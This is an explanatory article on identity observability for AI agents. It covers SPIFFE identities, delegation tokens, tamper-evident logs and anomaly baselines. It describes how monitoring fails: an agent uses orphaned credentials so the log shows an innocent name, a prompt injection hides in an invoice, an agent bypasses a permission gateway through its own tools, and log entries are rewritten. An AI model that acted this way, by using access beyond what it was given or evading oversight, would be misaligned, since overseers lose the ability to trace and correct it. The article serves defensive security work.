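# Identity observability: detecting anomalous AI agents from logs of their verified identities

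## What is identity observability, and why might it reveal a misbehaving AI agent?

Identity observability is the practice of recording what happens under each identity on an organisation's computer systems, and linking those records across systems, so that someone can compare the activity with what they expected. An identity is the name under which a person or program gains access to something. Security teams have long kept such records on employees. They now want them for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. An agent can read mail, query databases and pay bills, and for nearly all of that it has to identify itself to another system, which can log the request. Security teams hope these records will reveal a misbehaving agent, whether an attacker planted instructions in a document it read or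 the model pursued its goal in a way nobody approved.

### An invoice agent in the payroll database

Suppose a company runs an agent that processes invoices from suppliers. Day and night, it opens messages in one mailbox, looks up the matching purchase orders and enters payment requests in the accounting system. One night at 02:14, it queries the payroll database, which holds staff salaries and bank details. The agent presents a valid credential and the query succeeds, without anyone having guessed a password or exploited a bug.

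A credential is what a person or program presents to gain access, such as a password, key, token or certificate. The payroll database runs two checks. Authentication establishes whose credential it is, and authorisation determines whether that identity may carry out the operation, in this case reading payroll rows. Both checks passed. The database then added a line to its log, a time-stamped record of events, with the time, the name of the identity, the operation and the data accessed. How useful that line is to an investigator depends on the name it records.

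Perhaps the company set up the agent in a hurry, using its finance software's existing service account, which is an account that belongs to software rather than a person. Three programs now share that account: the invoice agent, a nightly payroll export, and a reporting tool. The third column below shows the names that the logs would record for fifteen minutes of activity, and the fourth shows the names they would record for the same activity if each program had its own identity.

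| Time | Operation | Name in the log: shared account | Name in the log: separate identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:05 | Read 1,900 payroll rows | svc-finance | payroll-export |
| 02:11 | Read one purchase order | svc-finance | invoice-agent |
| 02:14 | Read 40 payroll rows | svc-finance | invoice-agent |
| 02:20 | Read ledger totals | svc-finance | reporting-tool |

With the shared account, the investigator sees that svc-finance queried payroll at 02:14, as it does every night. If she suspects something anyway, she has to use network addresses, timings and any records the programs kept to work out which of the three sent the query. With separate identities, the query stands out because invoice-agent had never queried payroll before. She can also revoke invoice-agent's credential without stopping the payroll export.

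Agents often use borrowed credentials. In a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, wrote that users across industries give agents their own passwords, keys and session cookies. It ranked this practice above any novel exploit as a threat to agent systems. If the invoice agent logged in as a clerk in the finance department, every audit log would show the clerk's name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of August 2026, also calls credential sharing common, and recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

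Giving an agent a separate name is not enough unless the agent can also prove its identity. According to the same NIST post, a static API key, a fixed string that a program sends with its requests, does not prove identity because anyone who obtains the key can use it. An intruder who copied the invoice agent's key from a configuration file could make queries that the log would attribute to "invoice-agent".

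The fourth column therefore assumes a workload identity, which is stronger. A workload is a running piece of software, such as a process, a container or an agent instance, that needs access to other systems. Its identity consists of a name assigned by an issuer and a cryptographic credential that lets other systems verify the name. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) goes further and proposes binding each agent's short-lived identity to claims that others can check, such as a signature on its current code and model. Systems would check those claims again whenever the agent performed a critical operation.

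### From a log line to an alert

In the story so far, a person happened to read the log. A monitor checks the log continuously and can compare each line with a baseline, a model of an identity's normal activity learned from its past or from similar identities. The invoice agent's baseline would contain the mailbox, the purchase orders and the accounting system, with typical volumes and hours. When activity departs far enough from the baseline, the monitor raises an alert, a notice that someone or something should investigate.

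Security staff would want to know what kind of departure from the baseline the query is. If the agent's own permissions included payroll, the query may be privilege misuse, which means using access that the system permits for a purpose the agent was not given. If the agent instead came across another program's password and used it to get in, that is lateral movement, which means going from one system or account to others inside a network, usually with credentials found on the way. The query could also be the result of behavioural drift, a gradual move away from the baseline that can be harmful or legitimate. It would be legitimate if, for example, the company had begun to route a growing number of staff expense claims through the agent, so that looking up employees' bank details had slowly become part of its job.

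### The argument and where it can break

The case for watching agents through their identities rests on four steps:

1. Each agent has a distinct identity.
2. Systems log the agent's actions under that identity.
3. Someone can describe the normal activity of that identity.
4. Departures from the normal activity are informative.

A departure is informative if it is more likely when the agent is misbehaving than when it is not. In symbols, this is P(D | M) > P(D | not M), where D is a departure and M is misbehaviour. The larger the ratio of these two probabilities, the more one departure should raise an investigator's suspicion. When misbehaviour is rare, though, most alerts can be false even if the ratio is large.

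The argument is appealing largely because it requires little knowledge of the model. Whatever happened inside the invoice agent, it could not read payroll without presenting some credential to a database it does not run. However, each step of the argument can fail.

Even a company that carefully issues distinct identities may have agents that act under other names. Developers often run agents on their own machines under their own user accounts, and NIST notes that such an agent can impersonate its user. The post also warns that an agent with strictly limited access may find orphaned credentials, which no longer have an owner, and use them to gain more access. In the invoice case, this would be the worst outcome for the investigator. If the agent had found and used the export job's password, the line at 02:14 would show the least suspicious name possible, payroll-export.

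Logging failures are harder to notice. Many databases do not record reads unless an administrator turns that on, and an agent's own account of its work is only as reliable as the agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, recommends building each agent identity's baseline from logs that the agent does not write. Parnes co-founded a security company and has an interest in the matter, but his recommendation is still sound because an attacker who controls an agent also controls what it reports.

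Even an honest and complete database log starts only when the query arrives, so it may not show what caused the query. For example, a sentence hidden in a supplier's invoice could tell the agent to fetch salary data, an attack called prompt injection, and the payroll log would not contain that sentence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop found that traditional network, endpoint and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised agent actions. Participants also wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of what happens inside the AI system before it acts.

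An agent's normal activity can be hard to describe. The payroll export runs the same query every night, so its code almost fully determines its baseline. An agent chooses its steps afresh each time, and NIST describes agents as trying multiple paths to a goal in ways that are hard to predict. Some agents also exist too briefly to build up a history. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop with thousands of personal shopping assistants, each of which might last a few minutes. A monitor would have to judge such an agent by others of its kind. The invoice agent's normal activity is easier to describe because its task is narrow and repeats, whereas a general office assistant might have good reason to open almost anything.

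A departure from an agent's usual behavior can have an innocent explanation. A finance manager may have asked the agent to find out why one employee received an expense payment twice, which would explain the payroll query. An agent can also do serious damage while behaving as usual. If it accepts a forged invoice and pays a criminal's account, it uses the same mailbox, tables and kind of payment request as on any other day. Huang and colleagues describe an inventory agent with permission to update stock levels. It might set the whole inventory to zero, or update a product that the company has recalled, and conventional access control would typically not flag either action. A baseline of past quantities would probably catch the mass zeroing, but the monitor would also need the list of recalls to catch the update to the recalled product.

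The payroll query at 02:14 would produce the same line in the log whether the agent acted without instruction or followed an attacker's prompt injection. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action that follows from an attacker's prompt injection counts as instructed, so it is not a control incident. A control incident calls for a repair to the model or its controls, while a prompt injection calls for a repair to whatever let the attacker's text in. The investigator can use identity records to decide which agent to examine and what time to start from, but she will need other evidence to find the cause.

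### Zero trust and behaviour analytics

None of the four steps began with AI. The first two owe most to zero-trust architecture. In older corporate networks, a machine that had got inside could reach most of what was there. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularised the name "zero trust" in 2010 for the opposite policy, under which a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the network. NIST set out an architecture for it in 2020. A component evaluates each request according to who or what is making it and under what conditions. Because this component needs the requester's identity to make its decision, it is also a natural place to log that identity.

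The other two steps come from behaviour analytics. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a model of intrusion detection that built statistical profiles of users' normal activity from audit records and treated departures from those profiles as possible break-ins. Commercial products for spotting dishonest employees and stolen accounts followed. In the mid-2010s the industry changed the name from "user behaviour analytics" to "user and entity behaviour analytics", as the products began to cover servers, devices and service accounts.

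Agents fit neither half of that label well. An employee has a job, working hours and one account that lasts for years. A conventional service account belongs to software that does a few things in a fixed way. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that classic identity management assumes long-lived human accounts, while agents are short-lived, update themselves and may act for many users at once. An agent can work through the night at machine speed, like the payroll export, but it can also improvise like a member of staff, so it lacks the regular patterns that monitoring relies on for both people and conventional software.

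"Identity observability" is mostly a practitioners' term and is not standardised. "Observability" comes from control theory, where it describes how well one can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. Software engineers borrowed the word for logs and similar records. Official documents tend to use plainer words for the same activity, such as logging, auditing and monitoring.

### NIST's project on agent identity

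The closest official counterpart to identity observability is in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026). This concept paper comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. It proposes a project with five areas of interest: identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users who delegate authority to them, "Logging and Transparency", and tracking the data that flows into them. The logging area would tie specific actions to the identity of the non-human entity that took them, and "enable effective visibility into the actions taken, data generated, and outcomes".

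That wording covers having an identity and logging under it. The paper does not mention baselines or anomaly detection, which are the other half of the argument. It does raise a closely related difficulty, which is how to establish least privilege (the minimum access a task needs) for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". Anyone who cannot predict what an agent will need will also struggle to define what is abnormal for it.

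Two of the paper's questions to the public concern auditing. One is how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. The other is how to achieve non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can later plausibly deny an action, and how to trace the action back to a human authorisation. Intent is harder to log reliably than actions. The payroll database can record that invoice-agent read 40 rows, but only the agent or the software around it can supply a reason, and making the log tamper-proof doesn't ensure that the reason is true.

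The project would start with agents inside organisations, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it reaches. The invoice agent is one of these. A later phase would cover outside agents from untrusted sources.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses to the public comment period, which ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026. NCCoE has published a summary of the comments on a new online resource hub, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026. The page lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". NCCoE now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, and a draft project description is still to come.

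Two posts already draw on the comments. *Back to the Future*, published in August, covers bad habits such as credential sharing, permanent keys and overly broad access. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should be an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident trail that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. NCCoE plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with example implementations and build details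 from its laboratory.

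## How does an agent prove its identity, and how does the proof reach the log?

The name "invoice-agent" in the payroll log at 02:14 depends on checks that other systems made earlier that night. Suppose the company uses SPIFFE together with SPIRE, the software that implements the standard. The agent's full name might then be:

`spiffe://corp.example.com/finance/invoice-agent`

This string is a SPIFFE ID. The prefix `spiffe` marks the type of name. The trust domain, `corp.example.com`, covers the systems whose identities one authority signs. The path after it distinguishes this workload from others in the domain. Under SPIFFE's core specification, the administrator decides what a path means, so "finance" is only the company's own convention. The administrator can even use a random string as the path and keep its description in a separate registry, which anyone reading the logs would then need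 to interpret them.

### From machine to credential

SPIRE has a central server, which signs credentials, and a small program on each machine, which hands them out. SPIRE's documentation calls the small program an "agent", but it contains no AI, and "helper" is a less confusing word. Before a workload receives a credential, the server and helper check evidence about the machine and the workload, which is called attestation. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* gives the sequence in detail. For the invoice agent it would go roughly as follows:

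1. An administrator registers the agent. The entry pairs its SPIFFE ID with properties that a process must have to receive that ID, such as user ID 1042 and the program file `/opt/invoice-agent/run`.
2. The helper proves which machine it is running on. In Amazon's cloud, it typically sends the server an identity document for the virtual machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon. Elsewhere, the proof can be a private key in a security chip or a token that works only once.
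3. The server gives the helper a credential of its own and sends it the registration entries for that machine.
4. The helper requests a credential for each entry. The server signs them, and the helper keeps them ready.
5. The invoice agent starts and requests its identity over a local channel, without presenting a password. The helper gets the caller's process ID from the operating system, looks up its user ID and program file, and compares them with the entries.
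6. If they match, the helper hands over the credential, called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document).

The agent therefore needs no stored secret to obtain its first credential, so an intruder who copied its configuration file would find no permanent key.

What attestation proves depends on which properties the administrator chose. If the entry lists only user ID 1042, any program running under that user ID can obtain the invoice agent's identity, including a script that the agent has just written. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) lists container image hashes among the available properties. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, so this check would distinguish one build of the software from another but would not cover an invoice that the model reads an hour later.

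### From credential to log entry

An SVID contains the SPIFFE ID, the authority's signature and usually a public key. The workload holds the matching private key. SPIFFE defines three formats, and the choice affects how strong a log entry is as evidence.

| Format | What the agent presents | Is a copy enough to impersonate the agent? | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.509-SVID | A certificate, with proof of the private key for each connection | No | Minutes to hours |
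| JWT-SVID | A signed token | Yes, until it expires | Seconds to a few minutes |
| WIT-SVID | A signed token, with a separate proof of the private key | No | Minutes to hours |

With an X.509-SVID, the agent and the payroll database would use mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that protects ordinary web connections. Usually only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both sides do. The agent sends its certificate and uses its private key to sign data from the current exchange. The database checks that signature with the public key in the certificate, which shows that the other party can use the private key. Because the data is new each time, an intruder can't replay a recording of an earlier connection. The database then checks that an authority in the trust domain signed the certificate and that the certificate has not expired. Finally, it reads the SPIFFE ID, decides whether that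 identity may read payroll, and writes the log entry.

Many companies put a proxy or load balancer in front of their services. The TLS connection may then end at the proxy, so the database receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. A JWT-SVID can pass through because it travels inside the request. But it is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it, and SPIFFE therefore recommends X.509 certificates wherever possible. Even a service that legitimately receives the token could send it on to another service, whose log would then attribute the request to invoice-agent. A field naming the token's intended recipient limits this. The newer format in SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* avoids bearer tokens by also requiring the sender to prove that it holds the private key, but SPIFFE still labels that specification "incubating".

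The verified name can also be lost just before it reaches the log. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), which describes a working demonstration, calls this the "last mile" problem. Amazon's storage service, GitHub and Slack each expect their own kind of credential, so something has to translate the agent's verified token. If a gateway mapped invoice-agent to a database user called `finance_ro`, the payroll log would show only `finance_ro`, and the investigator would need the gateway's record to identify the agent.

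### When the agent acts for someone else

Suppose the payroll query was legitimate because Maria, a finance manager, had asked the agent to look into the duplicate expense payment. The payroll log should then record both Maria and the agent. When an agent acts with authority from a person or another agent, this is called delegation.

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a program obtain limited access on a user's behalf. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify how a program can trade one token for another, a procedure widely known by its document number, RFC 8693. The invoice agent sends an authorisation server two tokens, one representing Maria (the subject) and one representing itself (the actor). The server validates both and can issue a new token containing these fields, or claims:

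```
{
  "aud": "https://payroll.corp.example.com",
  "sub": "maria@corp.example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://corp.example.com/finance/invoice-agent"
  }
}
```

The `aud` claim gives the intended recipient, the outer `sub` gives the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` gives the party using it. If the agent had sent only Maria's token, the exchange would have produced impersonation instead of delegation, and only Maria's name would have appeared in the new token and the payroll log.

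Now suppose the invoice agent passes the lookup to a second agent, records-agent, which exchanges the token again. The server can nest the earlier actor inside the current one:

```
{
  "aud": "https://payroll.corp.example.com",
  "sub": "maria@corp.example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://corp.example.com/finance/records-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://corp.example.com/finance/invoice-agent"
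    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the most recent. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only" and require the payroll service to ignore them when it decides on access. An investigator can still use those names to see that the request came through invoice-agent.

In practice, a token may not contain a chain like this, because the specification lets the authorisation server decide whether to include both parties. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that there are no common rules for preserving or validating a chain over successive exchanges. It offers six sets of rules, including some that disclose only part of the chain or only the current actor. These would protect confidential details, but the payroll log alone would no longer show who started the request.

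A chain can also fail to form. In IETF notes from a July 2026 meeting on workload identity, Karthik Rampalli describes sub-agents that use the credentials of the orchestrator, the agent that starts and directs them, so every request appears to the receiving service to come from the orchestrator. Another participant asked how this could happen if each request needs proof that the sender holds a private key. Such proof stops someone from using a copied token without the key, but it does not help if the orchestrator lets its sub-agents use the key too.

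Systems can disagree about which token field identifies the user and which identifies the agent. In Red Hat's demonstration, a user called Alice delegates to an agent called summarizer-tech, and the resulting token has the agent in `sub` and Alice in `act`, the reverse of RFC 8693. A monitor that followed the standard would record that Alice was acting for the agent, and could add the agent's activity to her baseline.

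The same demonstration gives a good reason to log both the connection's identity and the token's claims. When summarizer-tech opens a document, the certificate on the connection belongs to agent-service, a gateway that many agents share. Only the token names the agent and Alice. If the document service logged only the certificate, it would attribute every agent's requests to the gateway.

### Protecting the log

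A correct entry is of little use if an intruder can edit it afterwards. One defence is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of records read, and keeps the last three digits. With a starting value of 1 and 1,900 records read, the first entry gives 7 × 1 + 1,900 = 1,907, which becomes 907. The last column shows what happens if an intruder changes the number of payroll rows logged at 02:14 from 40 to 4.

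| Time | Name | Records read | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:05 | payroll-export | 1,900 | 907 | 907 |
| 02:11 | invoice-agent | 1 | 350 | 350 |
| 02:14 | invoice-agent | 40 (changed to 4) | 490 | 454 |
| 02:20 | reporting-tool | 12 | 442 | 190 |

The change alters the fingerprint of that entry and of the one after it. A real chain computes each fingerprint as hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ), where eₙ is the full text of entry n, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. The toy version is easy to cheat because 1,040 rows at 02:14 would also give 490. Cryptographers design functions like SHA-256 so that finding another entry with the same fingerprint is infeasible.

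An intruder who controls the whole file can still recalculate every fingerprint, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter but valid chain. The log service therefore has to send its latest fingerprint to a separate system at regular intervals. If that system holds 442 and the file now ends in 190, someone has rewritten the log. The service can also sign each fingerprint, which helps as long as the intruder can't get the signing key.

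The agent's credential should not let it edit the log, and the log should preferably sit on a system with different administrators. Write-once storage goes further by blocking all changes and deletions for a fixed period. None of these measures can recover an event that the database never logged, and the chain is still valid without it. An investigator can sometimes spot the gap from another system's records. For example, the authorisation server may have issued a token for payroll at a time when the payroll log shows no activity.

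Comparing records like this requires synchronised clocks. Suppose the agent opened an email with a hidden instruction at 02:13:50 and queried payroll at 02:14:03. If the mail server's clock ran 30 seconds fast, its log would record the email at 02:14:20, and the investigator might rule it out as the cause. Small clock differences are normal, and the SPIFFE specification for WIT-SVIDs lets a service accept a token up to a couple of minutes after it expires, so a request logged just after expiry is weak evidence of abuse.

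The investigator can also join the access log to the records of how the agent got its credential. A WIT-SVID can carry a unique token ID for this purpose, and an X.509 certificate has a serial number. If every system recorded that number, the joined records for the query might look like this:

| Time | Written by | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 01:50:07 | SPIRE server | Signed certificate 7f3a for invoice-agent on machine fin-12 |
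| 01:52:30 | Helper on fin-12 | Gave certificate 7f3a to a process with user ID 1042 |
| 02:14:03 | Payroll database | Certificate 7f3a: read 40 payroll rows |

If the payroll database had also recorded a network address that did not belong to fin-12, the investigator would have reason to suspect a stolen key. Some commercial products already log the credentials they issue. According to HashiCorp's *SPIFFE*, the company's Vault software logs every authentication and every SVID it issues. Matching issuance records to the database's records may still not identify a single process, since several copies of an agent on one machine can share a credential.

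### What a verified identity proves

For the 02:14 query, the cryptography shows only that an authority in `corp.example.com` signed a certificate for invoice-agent and that whoever opened the connection could use the matching private key. The issuance records show that a process with the registered properties obtained that certificate on fin-12 at 01:52. All of this assumes that the SPIRE server, the machine's operating system and the administrator's registration were sound. An intruder with full control of fin-12 could probably obtain any identity registered for that machine. The intruder could not obtain identities registered only for other machines, because the server sends each helper only the entries it is authorised for.

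Facts the issuer checked at 01:52 may no longer be true at 02:14. According to SPIFFE, information in an SVID can become false before the SVID expires, particularly information about roles, group membership and ownership. If the company moved the agent to another team at 02:00, services would keep accepting a token that listed the old team until that token expired.

The cryptography also cannot show that the credential was used by its rightful holder. A thief who copies the private key along with the certificate can use both until the certificate expires. If a one-hour certificate is stolen five minutes after it is issued, the thief has 55 minutes to use it. Shorter lifetimes reduce this window but require the issuer to sign more often. Revoking a credential early is harder, and SPIFFE defines no mechanism for announcing that a particular WIT-SVID is no longer valid.

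A valid signature also doesn't reveal an agent's aims. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, write that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". A hijacked agent, which has valid credentials but follows an attacker's planted instructions, would pass every check described above. An agent's SPIFFE ID can support a claim about its origin, but what the agent can do depends on the policies of the services it contacts. In Red Hat's demonstration, an agent called "summarizer-everything" would have no access until someone wrote a policy granting it. HashiCorp therefore overstates the case when it writes that the ID proves an agent's "origin, capabilities, and trust level".

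### Agents from other organisations

Now suppose an agent run by another organisation, a supplier, contacts the company about a late payment. Its SPIFFE ID belongs to the supplier's trust domain. No central body registers trust domain names, so two organisations can choose the same one by accident. Their identity systems would still work internally, but the organisations could not connect them. If the names differ, the organisations can federate, which means exchanging the public keys that each needs to verify the other's credentials.

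After that, the company can verify that the supplier's authority signed a credential, but it still has to decide how much of the content to believe. SPIFFE gives the example of a credential from a partner's domain asserting that a shared customer has logged in and approved a request for data. An attacker who controls the partner's domain can make that assertion about any customer. A term such as "admin" can also mean different things in different domains. The issuance log for the supplier's agent is on the supplier's systems, so the investigator could not trace the credential back to a machine without the supplier's help.

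Federation also requires the two organisations to have an agreement in advance. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft from August, observes that an agent will often call a tool at an organisation that has no such agreement with the agent's own.

### The IETF's drafts in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, is working on several of these gaps. Its main group for the subject is Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). WIMSE's draft on workload credentials defines the token that the WIT-SVID builds on. At the July meeting, according to the IETF notes, this draft was in last call, the final round of comments within a working group. Drafts on proving possession of a key and on signing web requests were less advanced, and the group had not yet formally backed a proposal for finding another organisation's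 trust domain.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the draft most directly about AI. It treats agents as workloads and explains how to combine existing standards, including WIMSE and OAuth, rather than inventing a new protocol. The WIMSE working group has since adopted the work, and by 9 September a working-group draft had replaced the original. At the July meeting, one participant argued that the draft conflated definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program that holds only a client ID and a secret would count as one.

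Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a report on an industry conference, quotes NIST's Ryan Galluzzo as saying that more respondents to NIST's project on agent identity favoured evolving existing standards than replacing them. Otsuka and colleagues judge that authentication is the most mature part of agent identity and that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that delegation through a chain of several agents remains unsolved.

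Audit standards are further behind. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from May, would link audit records to attestation evidence and to receipts from a transparency service, so that others could check the trail from a user's intent to the agent's actions. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to discuss forming a working group on the subject. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that a session took place at its November meeting in San Francisco. She worries that traceability could let services link a person's activities across many agents and learn the person's goals. She also describes a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups about OAuth's client identifiers, which have never clearly distinguished a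 piece of software from one running instance of it.

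## How finely must agents be told apart, and what must each record say?

Suppose the invoice company has more invoices at the end of a quarter than one agent can process, and it starts four copies of the invoice agent. All four run the same program file under user ID 1042, so SPIRE names each of them invoice-agent. Because that name identifies only the software and not the running instance, the payroll log can no longer show which copy sent the query at 02:14.

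### Six levels of identity

An identity can cover anything from a whole company to a single action. The table applies six levels to the payroll query.

| Level | Name in the log | What the investigator can find out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | corp.example.com | Which company to contact | An agreement between companies |
| Service account | svc-finance | Which group of programs to examine | Blocking the account stops every program that uses it |
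| Agent type | invoice-agent | Which software to examine and who owns it | One registration for each kind of agent |
| Running instance | invoice-agent, instance 003 | Which copy to stop | One credential per copy, and more complicated policies |
| Session or task | Instance 003, task EXP-2291 | Which assignment led to the query | Every system has to pass on and log the task number |
| Tool call | Task EXP-2291, call 17, message 5c2e | Which user message authorised the query | A check and a record for every action |

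A company does not need the finest level of identification everywhere. Flanagan points out that the information a service needs depends on its purpose, such as settling liability or blocking malicious requests, and that the service may not need to identify the agent at all. For example, a supplier whose website answers stock enquiries from anyone has little use for the agent's instance number.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system that checks permissions for each tool call. The user signs each message to the agent with a secret key, and the signature also covers a timestamp and a number that works only once. A gateway on a separate machine checks the signature and marks the message as the active one for that session. To use a tool, the agent must send the gateway the active message's identifier. The gateway then applies the permissions of the user who signed the message and logs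 the decision.

The gateway's decision added at most 0.03 milliseconds per call in Kodathala's tests. The main burden is that the company has to give every user a key and turn off the agent's own tools. When Kodathala left those tools on in two agent products, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

Even a perfect record at this level can point to the wrong cause. If Maria asks the agent to process an invoice, a prompt injection in the invoice could lead to the payroll query. The log will then tie that query to Maria's message, even though she didn't ask for it.

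### Four copies with one name

Many companies run their agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a blog post from the software company Solo.io, describes a common set-up that combines Kubernetes with Istio, which manages connections between services. Kubernetes runs each copy of a program in a "pod" and assigns the pod a service account. Istio exchanges the account's token for a certificate containing a SPIFFE ID based on the account's name. If an administrator sets `replicas: 4`, four pods share one service account and therefore one SPIFFE ID.

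This does no harm with ordinary web services, because their copies are interchangeable. But copies of an agent can come to behave differently, because each reads different material and may build up its own memory. The post imagines a trading agent that suddenly buys cryptocurrency at 3 a.m., with valid keys and within its permissions, while three copies of the same code each do something else.

A shared name can hide the deviating copy. Suppose each of the four copies of the invoice agent reads an average of 50 purchase orders an hour, with a standard deviation (the typical variation around the average) of 10. An attacker then makes one copy read 90 in an hour, which is 4 standard deviations above its own average. If the other three copies read their usual 50, the total in the shared log rises from 200 to 240. If the copies vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 10 × √4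 = 20, so the total is only 2 standard deviations above average. A monitor that raises an alert at 3 standard deviations would therefore catch the copy only if it were logged under its own name.

If one of n copies, each with standard deviation σ, exceeds its average by d, the excess is d/σ standard deviations in its own record and d/(σ√n) in the pooled record. With 100 copies and σ = 10, an excess of 40 purchase orders is 4 standard deviations in the copy's own record but only 0.4 in the pooled record.

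The payroll query would stand out even under the shared name if none of the four copies had queried payroll before. Pooling the copies' records mainly hides changes in how much each copy does. But if the investigator revoked the shared identity, she would stop all four copies in the busiest week of the quarter.

The Solo.io post proposes adding an instance number to each name:

```
spiffe://acme.com/ns/trading/sa/trading-agent-sa/instance/001
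spiffe://acme.com/ns/trading/sa/trading-agent-sa/instance/002
```

The post also raises the objection that policies become hard to write. An administrator can list four fixed names in an access policy, but not names that the system will generate next week. The post does not resolve this problem. One answer is to grant permissions to the agent type, for example through a rule that admits any name beginning with `.../trading-agent-sa/instance/`, and to use the full name only for logging and for blocking a single copy.

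Amazon Web Services (AWS) has begun to offer something similar. Its customers grant permissions to an IAM role, which several programs can take on. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, a preview now gives agents under the same role separate SPIFFE-compliant identities. AWS assigns them using attestation information from the service that runs each agent, and customers can trace actions to individual agents in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. The role can keep its permissions, so customers don't have to rewrite every policy. At its re:Invent conference, AWS also announced IAM for Agents, which ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes as giving a verifiable identity to every agent and sub-agent. This would help with sub-agents that currently use the credentials of the agent that started them.

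### Attribution against history

When agents are short-lived, giving each one a separate identity leaves little history for learning its normal behavior. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, the security chief of a software company gives the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team might see the network traffic and still struggle to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process had created the agent for a single job. A unique identity would show which agent it was, but a monitor would have only 30 seconds of history for that identity, all of it from the session in question.

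Giving agents finer, shorter-lived identities improves attribution but leaves less history to learn from for each identity. If the invoice company started a new instance, with its own identity, for each of 600 invoices a day, it would have 18,000 identities after 30 days, each with a single session. If all the instances shared one name, the company would have 18,000 sessions of history under that name but no way to tell which instance ran which session.

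The company can have both if each record contains a unique instance name and longer-lasting attributes, such as the agent type, owner, model version and task. The investigator searches by instance, while the monitor groups sessions by attribute and compares each new instance with others of its kind.

Someone still has to choose which attributes to group sessions by. Each added attribute makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer sessions in the group. For example, if the company changed the agent's model on day 20, only the last 6,000 sessions would come from the new version. If 1% of those concerned duplicate payments, the monitor would have 60 sessions to compare with Maria's request. Because the attributes are separate fields, the company can change the grouping later without issuing new identities.

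The attributes should come from the issuer or a company registry, not the agent, because a hijacked agent could label its task "payroll audit" and the monitor would then compare it with payroll auditors. The model version is also better left out of the SPIFFE ID, since every update would change the ID and could break policies that list it.

### What a useful record contains

If the 02:14 query came from Maria's request to look into the duplicate expense payment, a full record might look like this:

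```
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T02:14:03Z",
  "instance": "spiffe://corp.example.com/finance/invoice-agent/instance/003",
  "agent_type": "invoice-agent",
  "model_version": "model-a-2026-10",
  "owner": "accounts-payable",
  "delegating_user": "maria@corp.example.com",
  "task": "EXP-2291: duplicate payment to employee 4471",
  "resource": "payroll/bank_details",
  "action": "read 40 rows",
  "decision": "allow"
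}
```

No single system has all of this information. The payroll database can supply the time, resource, action and decision, and it reads the instance from the certificate. A registry supplies the agent type, model version and owner. The token that the agent obtained by exchange identifies the delegating user, and the system that assigned the work supplies the task number. The log should keep the values that applied at 02:14, because the agent may have a new owner or model by the time anyone investigates.

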